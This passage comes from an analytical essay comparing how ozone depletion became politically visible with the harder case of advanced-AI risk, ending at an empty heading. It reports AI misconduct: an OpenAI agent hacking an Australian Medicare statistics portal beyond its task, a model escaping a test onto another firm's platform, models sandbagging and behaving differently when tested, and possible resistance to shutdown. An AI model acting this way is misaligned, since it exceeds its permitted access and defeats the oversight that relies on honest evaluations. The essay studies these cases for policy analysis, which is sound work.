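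The company explanation does not easily account for West Germany, which supported the resolution for a binding treaty in March 1985 even though Hoechst was based there. The German public had not yet heard of the ozone hole, so alarm about it cannot have been the reason either. Wardle and colleagues found that governments reacted most strongly where the media were interested and environmental movements were vocal, as they were in the United States in the 1970s.

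According to Parson, most European publics were fairly indifferent to ozone. Americans had learned about the issue in connection with spray cans more than ten years before the map appeared. This comparison suggests that the map alone was not enough to produce the treaty, but that earlier public concern may have contributed. A country that had already given up CFC sprays had less to lose from a treaty, and its companies had more reason to want one.

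Fear of cancer had even less influence on the governments of poorer countries. Benedick recalled an Indian diplomat telling him early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years, and rich countries later set up a fund to help them. India and China joined only after governments agreed on the fund in 1990.

### When DuPont had substitutes

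According to some accounts, governments could agree in 1987 because DuPont already had replacements for CFCs. Physics Today's *Climate warriors skirmish in the media over ozone memories* (2015) quotes Shultz, who wrote that the company had developed a set of replacements at a reasonable cost and that this success "became the basis for the Montreal Protocol". European negotiators suspected at the time that Reagan's officials favoured strict controls because American companies had secretly developed substitutes.

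The documents from 1987 support a weaker claim. American producers had started looking for substitutes in the 1970s and had made significant progress by 1986. But in May 1987 Moore wrote that nobody would have good estimates of the cost of substitutes until companies had more experience. According to Benedick, the treaty's targets initially could not be met with the best available technology, and chemical companies began competing to develop substitutes after it was signed. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives went to a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. DuPont had promising chemicals in 1987, but not a full range of products ready to sell. Shultz has the order partly backwards, because the treaty gave companies the certainty they needed to invest.

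DuPont supported an international freeze in 1986, but told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to OxSci, an Oxford student magazine. The magazine compares this to the tobacco industry's tactics, but the word "unilateral" suggests another motive. If only the United States restricted CFCs, DuPont would lose sales to foreign producers. A treaty would restrict those producers too and create a world market for substitutes. DuPont warned that unless most countries joined a phase-out, other manufacturers would move production to countries that had not signed.

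Sunstein says DuPont's reasons remain unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company may have worried about its reputation and seen a chance to sell something better. American industry generally stayed out of Hodel's campaign against the treaty, so the campaign lacked what could have been its strongest support.

### After the signing

Evidence about the ozone hole had a much stronger effect once scientists knew the cause. The first results of the NASA flights came out about two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed. The Ozone Trends Panel released its report blaming CFCs on 15 March 1988, the day after the Senate approved the treaty. Sunstein lists the panel among the influences that led to the treaty, but it reported six months after the signing.

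The negotiators had treated the ozone hole as an anomaly in 1987, but the panel's findings made closing it the purpose of the treaty. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to more than 2 before ozone collapsed. By 1988 the stratosphere held about 3 parts per billion, and the amount was still rising. Holding chlorine at that level would have made the hole permanent. For ozone to recover, governments had to bring chlorine back down to 2 parts per billion or less, which meant going well beyond the 50 per cent cut they had just agreed.

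DuPont reversed its position within three weeks. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in emissions. On 24 March, nine days after the panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Public opinion can hardly have changed enough in that time to explain the reversal. The panel's report is a much more likely trigger, though the decision would have been harder without a treaty in place and substitutes in development. In a 2001 address, Benedick described the proof that CFCs caused the hole as the "smoking gun", after which governments moved rapidly to strengthen the treaty.

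Britain's change of position is harder to attribute to one cause. In 1988 Friends of the Earth threatened its boycott, aerosol companies promised to give up most of their CFCs, and Thatcher took up the global environment as a cause. ICI also saw more clearly that it could make money from substitutes. By the London meeting of 1990, the European Community was itself asking for a clear timetable for further cuts. Scientific evidence, consumer pressure and ICI's interests had all shifted within about two years, and any of them could have changed the government's mind.

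The case that public alarm influenced policy is strongest for February 1992, when the Senate voted for a faster phase-out three days after NASA warned about the Arctic. Scientists already had good evidence for acting sooner, but the prospect of a hole over the United States got politicians to act on it at once.

### How the explanations fit together

Public alarm in the 1970s had some of its largest effects years later, through laws and companies. Concern about spray cans encouraged Congress to pass the 1977 law that let the EPA restrict CFCs without conclusive proof of harm. The Natural Resources Defense Council's lawsuit then gave the agency its 1987 deadline. The economists warned in their notes for Reagan that controls forced on the country by Congress or the courts would give foreign producers "a free ride". Companies had the same worry, so the threat of American rules gave both the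 economists and the companies a reason to want a treaty, whether or not the public was still alarmed in 1986.

The explanations based on experts, costs and company profits are also compatible. Experts supplied the forecasts, economists used them to show that controls were worth the expense, and companies could accept controls if their competitors faced them too. The disagreement is over what would have happened without the ozone hole. Governments would probably still have agreed on something in 1987, because they had already set the date and the United States had several other reasons to press for controls. The result might have been closer to the freeze the Europeans wanted. It is much harder to see why they would have agreed to end CFC production only three years later. The hole and the evidence of its cause showed that the 1987 cuts were too small, and public concern made it politically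 risky to leave them unchanged.

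## Why AI risk is harder to make visible

By 1988, people who wanted controls on CFCs had a satellite map, a count of expected cancers and a measured loss of ozone. People who want controls on advanced AI have nothing as clear. Some of the obstacles to making AI risk visible will probably last, but researchers and governments could remove others.

"AI risk" can mean several things. The closest parallel to ozone depletion is large-scale harm, up to human extinction, from advanced systems that act against their developers' intentions or that people misuse, for instance to make biological weapons. AI also causes harm now. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) lists fraud, sexual images of children, copyright violation and deepfakes that undermine democracy. These harms are much easier to report because their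 victims can describe what happened to them. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) thinks constant talk of extinction has made matters worse.

### Ozone and AI compared

| Property | Ozone depletion | Advanced AI | Could the difference be removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical quantity with a long baseline | Dobson units, recorded at Halley Bay since the 1950s | Test scores, mostly a few years old | Partly |
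| A single picture | The satellite map | None | Only with something to map |
| A known bodily harm | Skin cancer and cataracts | None specific to AI | For some kinds of misuse |
| An agreed cause | Chlorine from CFCs, by 1988 | Often disputed after an incident | Partly |
| Exposure shared across borders | Yes, though unequal | Yes, in the worst cases | Little difference to remove |
| Something a person can do | Buy a different spray can | Little, apart from politics | Partly |
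| A hazard that does not react to being measured | Yes | No, because a model may behave differently in a test | Probably lasting |

British scientists noticed the collapse of Antarctic ozone because they had measured it at the same place for 27 years. AI researchers tend to replace a test once models do well on it, so they rarely build up such a long record. They could keep some old tests and publish the results every year, but this would track what AI can do, not how dangerous it is. Ozone measurements don't directly measure danger either, but scientists could use them to estimate the increase in ultraviolet light and the number of cancers it would cause. Nobody has a comparable method for estimating the chance of catastrophe from AI test scores.

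Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula to show what is missing:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

For ozone depletion, the hazard was stronger UV-B, the exposure was the number of people under it, and their vulnerability depended largely on their skin. Scientists could estimate all three. For AI, everyone alive could be exposed, but Benthall objects that people describe the hazard only as "AI", which is too vague to measure.

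Forecasters therefore often state the final probability directly. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Ball complains that hardly anyone asked how Hubinger got the figure. Amanda Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) argues that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. It also misreports Hubinger's estimate, giving the deadline as 2030. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 per cent chance by 2030 implies more than twice the yearly risk of a 10 per cent chance by 2036.

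The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent would save over eight million lives on average. Thomas Moore did similar arithmetic for Reagan's cabinet in 1987. But if the true reduction in extinction risk were a thousand times smaller, the figure would be about eight thousand lives, and no measurement could show which figure was right. Gowers says he does not know how worried to be.

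AI risk also lacks a picture. The summary of Mudd's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* describes the feared outcome as "a disaster we cannot comprehend", and a data centre looks the same whether the system running in it is safe or dangerous. Ozone loss was just as invisible until NASA scientists mapped it in contours and colours, which they could do because they had a number for each place on the globe. Someone could draw a similar map for AI if there were a comparable quantity to plot.

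Popular culture already has an image of AI risk in Skynet, the military computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) uses it to discuss whether officials would notice an AI system crossing a dangerous threshold, and explains that killer robots are not the real concern. The explanation is needed because Skynet, as a bridging metaphor, could mislead people as much as the word "hole" did. Someone watching for armed robots may ignore a program that copies itself to another company's computers.

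### Harm, cause and remedy

People associated ozone loss with skin cancer, but no disease brings AI catastrophe to mind in the same way. In *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a Your Undivided Attention podcast episode with Susan Solomon, a host suggested starting the discussion of AI risk with AI companions, chatbots that some people treat as friends. Ozone loss seemed more relevant once scientists found it over the inhabited north, and the host thought companions might similarly bring AI into people's daily lives.

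Focusing on AI companions would probably get attention, but it could also repeat the confusion between the ozone hole and global warming. People might think that safer companions had solved the larger problem. Campaigners worried about biological weapons have a better option, because they can describe a specific disease and how it kills.

The cause of an AI incident is often unclear. When an OpenAI model got out of a test and into another company's platform, news reports said it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blamed OpenAI's poor security, according to Ball. Both could be true, since weak security may allow a model's dangerous behaviour to do damage. Investigators have an advantage over atmospheric chemists because computers can record everything a model does. Outside experts with access to those records could settle many arguments about what happened, though not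 always about why it happened.

The main similarity between ozone depletion and an AI catastrophe is that the harm from either would cross borders. But governments and companies expect to gain a great deal from leading in AI, whereas no country expected that releasing CFCs faster than others would give it power over them.

Individuals can also do less about AI than they could about ozone. Solomon doubts that anything would have happened on ozone if Americans had not given up spray cans. A chemist could test whether a spray can was "CFC-free", but nobody can yet certify that a model is free of dangerous tendencies. A regulator could instead certify companies' safety practices, and customers could use that to choose between companies. This would be useful, though good practices do not guarantee a safe model.

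Unlike the ozone measured by a Dobson instrument, an AI model may react to being tested, and this is the hardest difference to remove. Researchers have found models that deliberately do worse on evaluations of their abilities. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 trials. If it behaves the same way outside tests, a statistician could be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 0.3 per cent of the time. If it can recognise a test, that limit applies only to its behaviour in tests. Better disguised tests and ways of examining a model's internal workings may help, but more capable models may also be better at recognising tests.

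### Observed harm and precursors

The ozone hole was a part of the predicted harm that had already happened. Rowland and Molina had warned that CFCs would destroy ozone, and by 1985 the loss was far greater than anyone had forecast. Once scientists had shown that CFCs were responsible, the remaining steps, that less ozone lets through more UV-B and that more UV-B causes more cancer, rested on well-understood physics and long medical experience with the effects of sunlight.

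Most evidence about AI catastrophe consists of precursors, events that might lead to a disaster but are not yet part of one, such as a model deceiving its testers. To cause a catastrophe, the model would also have to deceive people outside tests, evade attempts to control it, gain the means to do enormous damage, and use them. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee whose warnings drew wide coverage in September 2026, pointed to the OpenAI hacking incident when CNN asked him how extinction could come about. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all the evidence he had. That would have been fair, because the incident is evidence for only some of these steps.

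People can agree that a precursor to catastrophe has occurred and still disagree about whether to worry. Suppose two people think a catastrophe requires five steps. One gives each step a 30 per cent chance once the steps before it have happened, and the other gives it 80 per cent. Their overall estimates are 0.2 per cent and 33 per cent. If an incident convinces both that the first step has occurred, their estimates rise to 0.8 per cent and 41 per cent, which are still about fifty times apart. The example understates the risk because it counts only one of the several ways a catastrophe could come about.

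Between 1974 and 1984, ozone scientists also had only precursors. They had found CFCs in the air and worked out the chemistry in the laboratory, but official forecasts of the eventual ozone loss kept changing. The evidence on AI today resembles that evidence more than it resembles the British graph of 1985. The US government still banned most CFC sprays in 1978, so precursors can be enough to prompt a measure that costs little.

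### What earlier warning shots led to

Many AI policy specialists expect that a warning shot would push governments to cooperate. An essay for people in that field checked the idea against four past crises.

| Event | Harm | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Negligible radiation, in one country | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Severe ozone loss over Antarctica | The Montreal Protocol, two years later |
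| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Fallout across much of Europe | Two binding conventions within five months |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Deaths worldwide, with the virus's origin disputed | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States or direct enforcement |

The essay concludes that an event is more likely to produce an agreement if a trusted international body with technical expertise already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are reasonably aligned, and a workable solution is ready. After Chernobyl, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency had the experts to draft conventions, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

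AI falls short on most of these conditions. There is no comparable agency for AI, its failures are hard to attribute, and the leading countries are rivals. The essay therefore warns that even a dramatic incident may not easily lead to an agreement. It recommends building institutions in advance and using smaller incidents to practise. For example, after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up a system for inspecting one another, which became the model for a worldwide system after Chernobyl.

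The recommendation is sensible, but four cases are weak evidence for five conditions. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so four cases leave at least 28 combinations unexamined. The essay also derives its conditions from cases that people in AI policy often cite, and it uses the same cases to illustrate them. It does note that the conditions overlap, and it describes the result as a rough map.

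The essay also counts very different agreements as successes. The Chernobyl conventions required governments to warn each other of accidents and provided for help afterwards, which is far easier to accept than giving up an industrial product. DuPont's substitutes for CFCs were not ready, although the essay says the company had already developed profitable ones. The ozone treaty, the most successful of the four, may therefore not have met the condition of a ready solution. Britain and France also resisted strict controls, so governments' interests were only partly aligned.

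The failure to control atomic energy internationally, a case from outside the set, supports the condition about aligned interests. The United States proposed international control in 1946, when the destructive power of the atomic bomb was already clear. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and had its own bomb by 1949. The GW Regulatory Studies Center blames Cold War mistrust for the failure.

A warning shot might even make rival developers hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, learning that a catastrophe would be worse than expected barely reduces the pressure to deploy first, and even increases it if developers trust their own systems more than their rivals'.

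Suppose a company thinks its own system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20 per cent chance. It believes that winning would halve the risk, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the more important winning seems. In the model, a warning shot helps only if it leads governments to change the incentives, for instance by making developers liable for damage. This result assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing, which may be too strong. CFC producers did not face this problem, because none of them could claim to protect the ozone layer by selling more CFCs than its competitors.

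### Whether ozone is a fair model

Some people think ozone depletion was too easy a problem to teach us much about AI. When Tom Dlal praised the Montreal Protocol on an online forum in 2024, one reply called ozone depletion "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", since there were few factories and the substitutes were simple. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) notes that the firms making the harmful chemicals had substitutes available or in development. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the treaty also benefited from scientific consensus and financial help for poorer countries. It adds that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of organisations and gives them more immediate reasons to compete.

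Edward Parson, the historian of the ozone negotiations, rejects the claim that substitutes made the treaty easy. In a reply published by Grist (2011), he explained that any competent chemist could have named a couple of dozen possible alternatives in 1974, and that producers' laboratories soon found possible ways to make them. *lost in ozone again* (2011) quotes him as saying that the advances that proved the alternatives practical came only after governments had decided on the 50 per cent cut.

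The ozone problem looks easier in hindsight than it did in 1986, but it still had advantages that AI lacks. Chemists knew what kind of product might replace CFCs, while nobody has a list of technologies that offer what advanced AI does without the danger. CFCs were also not especially profitable. Solomon, who says she is no expert on AI, thinks its developers will resist change harder because they expect to make enormous amounts of money. Another reply to Dlal correctly pointed out that AI, like the CFC industry, is concentrated, with only a handful of leading laboratories. But the reply was wrong to suggest that one government could control them all, since China has strong developers of its own.

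Supporters of the analogy sometimes make the ozone agreement look too easy in another way. Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), the web page for the Solomon podcast, repeats the popular error that the whole world signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Readers who believe this may conclude that an AI agreement is useless until every country joins, even though a few countries with most of the industry could start one.

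*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that AI combines the danger of extinction associated with nuclear and biological weapons with the economic sacrifices that environmental treaties require. People planning an AI agreement can learn about rivalry from arms control, and about persuading an industry to change from the ozone case.

### Acting before the harm is visible

Governments do not always need a disaster or a frightened public to reach an agreement. They agreed the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before any major disaster in either place, and the Vienna Convention two months before the British reported the ozone loss. In 2016, in Kigali, they extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, substitutes for CFCs that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Solomon says there was hardly any public demand for this, but industry and environmental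 groups both wanted it. These agreements do not show that an AI agreement would be easy, because they either required little of governments at first or had companies' support.

Waiting for a clear signal can be dangerous. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants a ban now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The GW Regulatory Studies Center gives examples of governments that reacted late. In 1988 a student's self-copying program disabled about a tenth of the early internet within a day, and no agency had been watching for such programs. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies, although most scientists had agreed that it was too soon to attempt this. China made the practice a crime only afterwards.

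Rowland made the same argument about CFCs. Waiting could be even riskier with AI if a system that could cause unmistakable harm could also resist being shut down. Solomon suggests asking how hard a mistake would be to undo. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot from its own website within hours, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Researchers might be able to produce a warning shot without waiting for an accident. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how to set up controlled demonstrations that are convincing but not dangerous. These two aims partly conflict, because tighter control over the conditions makes it easier for critics to say that the researchers produced the behaviour themselves.

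### The sceptics' case

AI catastrophe may have no convincing image because the case for it is weak. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has set the terms of the debate, helped by a long history of stories about intelligent machines. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but objects that people trusted them mainly because they had worked on the technology. He also cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who thinks claims about extinction can hide present dangers, intentionally or not.

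Ball is right that someone can build an AI system without being good at predicting its effects on society, but we cannot tell whether a warning is true just from who gives it. CFC producers spent years playing down the danger of their product. If they had instead exaggerated the danger to seem important, scientists would still have had to check the chemistry.

The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, places warnings about AI in a long line of failed predictions of doom. After the First World War, politicians predicted that gas would wipe out European civilisation in the next war, but armies hardly used it when that war came. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau said that nothing could prevent a nuclear third world war. Mueller thinks AI forecasters are more cautious, because anyone who predicts a 10 per cent chance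 of extinction can claim afterwards to have been 90 per cent right.

His complaint about the 10 per cent forecast is justified, because a forecast of this kind is almost impossible to discredit. Suppose someone thinks the risk over the next decade is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. If humanity survives the decade, the odds should shift only to about 53 to 47 in favour of the lower figure.

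Mueller's history is weaker evidence. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so his list could contain only failed ones. Some of the dangers on it may also have receded because people took them seriously. He quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial saying that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", which supports heeding warnings more than ignoring them. The worst forecasts about ozone did not come true either, because governments phased out CFCs.

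The lack of a picture of AI risk is poor evidence for either side, since ozone depletion was already real in 1980, when there was no picture of it. But Rowland and Molina had made claims that other scientists could test long before anyone saw a hole. Sceptics can reasonably ask people who warn about AI to make testable claims too. For example, a forecaster who puts the risk at 10 per cent could say what they expect to see within two years if they are right, and what would make them lower the figure.

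## Testing candidate signals of AI risk

A salient signal is an event, number or picture that makes a risk noticeable and credible to non-experts. By December 2026, people worried about advanced AI could point to misbehaving agents, graphs of progress, warnings from employees, an alarming discovery about encryption, and local effects such as data centres. These signals differ in how much outsiders can check, and in whether they show that AI is dangerous or only that it is capable.

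### Incidents and the Medicare breach

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*. In one, an agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicine. It was an internal model without the usual safeguards, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public files.

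| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office finds out | 92 |
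| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |
| 10 November | The government accepts a review's 18 recommendations | 144 |

The Australian government learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI itself found the breach only by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, quotes a security researcher who thought the slow detection was the main lesson, because if a well-funded laboratory could not see what its own agent was doing, other organisations should not assume that they could.

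Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and ordered an urgent review. In November his government said it would set up an AI safety regulator (The Queenslander, *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach*, 2026). It also planned "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

Some coverage made the response sound firmer than it was. The headline of Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes Australia as requiring companies to report incidents, but the article quotes a recommendation that the government "consider" doing so. The government published the recommendations without the findings behind them, so the public cannot judge whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

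Australia's work on AI law also began before the breach. In September Albanese said that the lessons of the breach would inform legislation his government was already developing. Three days before he announced the breach, Australia had joined 21 other countries in calling for global oversight of AI. As with the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol, the event better explains how strong the measures are than why they exist.

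Reports of the breach could easily have misled people about the harm. The Straits Times headline *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) sounds as if the agent reached patient records. The portal held statistics, and by late September investigators had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. Readers who first assumed that medical files had been stolen might trust the next report less after learning this.

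The number of published cases is also hard to interpret. If all 19 came from OpenAI's review, and it covered only two billion runs, there was about one published case for every 100 million runs. That could mean that serious misbehaviour is very rare, or that OpenAI found or published only a small part of it. A company that searches harder will report more cases, just as doctors who check more moles record more skin cancers, so it may look less safe than a rival that publishes nothing.

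### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, graphs their progress in minutes and hours, units that everyone knows. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly one hour. At that rate, it would reach eight hours, a full working day, by December 2026.

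"AI can do a day's work by itself" is much easier to understand than a reading in Dobson units. But people who repeat it tend to leave out that the model fails half the time on tasks that long, and that it succeeds four times in five only on tasks several times shorter. The test tasks are also tidier than most jobs.

Like other AI test results, METR's graph shows ability rather than danger. Customers want models that can work for longer, so a company could put the same graph in a sales presentation. A graph of falling ozone had no such use. To make METR's graph a warning, a speaker has to explain what a model could do in a day but not in an hour, such as break into a computer network, and why it might do so.

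### Pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text (usually a word or part of one) from what comes before. Researchers then measure how well it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, reports this loss for OpenAI's models under its other name, log-perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

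The table gives some of the values, from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss back into a typical probability, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
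| Models that OpenAI expects to have further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Few people would be alarmed to hear that a model's guesses had improved from 40 to 47 per cent. Nobody has an equivalent of the ozone scientists' amplification factors for converting a model's loss (its prediction error) into abilities, let alone into harm. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping advanced AI, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

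The recent change in the curve is more striking than its level. In a paper for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

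A steep line can persuade readers of more than the data support, as the short time axis on the British ozone graph showed. OpenAI tested only thirteen models, only some of which came after the change, on a small sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the way OpenAI measured loss might explain the curve's shape. The blogger doubts this, but points out that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces, which could shift the numbers if it did not correct for the difference.

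People also disagree about whether the curve is bad news, whereas few people who saw the ozone map thought it showed something improving. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the curve as evidence that an established method still works. Cotra and Denain saw it as an acceleration that needed explaining.

A more serious weakness is that loss does not reflect the later stages of training, in which models learn to reason through problems and use tools. Loss differed little between GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, though the newer model could do far more.

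Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this gap for models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, scores on a general index of ability still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best such models (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

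Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing his own company's curve. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that loss captures only part of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game a limit on it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. For example, a company close to the limit could stop pretraining early and teach the model the missing skills in the second stage, so that the model kept improving while its loss stayed within the limit.

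With the Dobson unit, two stations could measure the ozone over the same place and compare their results, and a government could check a scientist's claim with its own instrument. Neither curve allows both kinds of check. OpenAI's figure depends on OpenAI's private code and its own way of dividing text. An outside body could fix part of this problem by keeping a secret set of texts and testing every company's models on it.

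Loss may be more useful as a technical measure, like chlorine in the stratosphere. The public never followed chlorine in parts per billion, but scientists used it to work out how far governments had to cut emissions. Negotiators could use loss similarly, along with other measures, while the public learned about the danger from something else. They would still need to establish what level of loss is safe, as ozone scientists did for chlorine after the Antarctic discovery.

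### Warnings from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

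Employees of AI companies have used models that the public has not seen, so they can know things that nobody else does, but outsiders can't check most of what they say. Rowland and Molina published their chemistry, so a hostile chemist at DuPont could test it, but a reader of the Axios report had to decide whether to trust the employees.

Many people suspect that such warnings help the companies. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also implies that the model is extremely powerful, which may impress investors. Strict rules can also keep out smaller competitors. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

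The suspicion is reasonable, but a self-serving warning can still be true. It helps to consider what people give up by issuing a warning. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would show competitors where the company stood. Employees who want their company to hold back its best model are asking it to give up revenue, and they may be lowering the value of their own shares. A company that warns about AI in general but asks for no limits on itself gives up much less.

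The letter and the report also don't identify a particular danger for the public to watch for. The 1,100 signatures show that the signers are worried, but not how many of their colleagues declined to sign. Employees could make their warnings easier to judge by describing the tests that changed their minds, or by asking their employers to let outside evaluators repeat those tests.

### The cryptography announcement

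On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the public about a dangerous discovery in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms and gives no methods or exact dates. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose.

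The warning had come out in pieces over the previous week. On Monday Anthropic described a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, and it was unrelated to the other weaknesses. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It described the discoveries as "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

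Both statements may have been accurate. Replacing encryption takes years, and a spy can copy an encrypted message now and read it later, so an organisation might need to start at once even if nobody could yet exploit the weakness. But few people would work out from two official notices how both could be true. In a single notice, officials could have told banks and government departments what to replace and by when, and told everyone else that they did not need to do anything yet.

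Investors reacted before they knew what the danger was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. By Saturday an American official was assuring the public that "Bank accounts are not being drained" and that nobody needed to hoard food. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to almost $44,700 after the joint statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The statement did not reveal whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures.

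The companies had a good reason to withhold the details, since a published method would have helped attackers. The most convincing evidence that an AI system has a dangerous ability may be unsafe to publish, whereas Joseph Farman could publish his ozone readings without worsening the depletion.

The public therefore had to rely on other evidence. The strongest evidence was that two rival companies had separately made similar discoveries. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also called the discovery new and valid. But the NSA had briefed the centre, so its judgment may not have been fully independent. If the weakness is practical enough to exploit, the companies could decode a test message chosen by outside cryptographers, which would prove the ability without revealing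 the method.

The announcement led to quick action. Eight technology companies backed the NSA's call, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. They could act quickly partly because the replacement already existed, with published standards that the weaknesses do not affect. But people may conclude that once everyone has switched, the danger from AI is over. The models that found these weaknesses could find others, in software or biology, for which no replacement is ready. The discovery is also evidence of what AI can do for the people who control it, but it provides little evidence of whether AI might act against them.

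### Data centres and jobs

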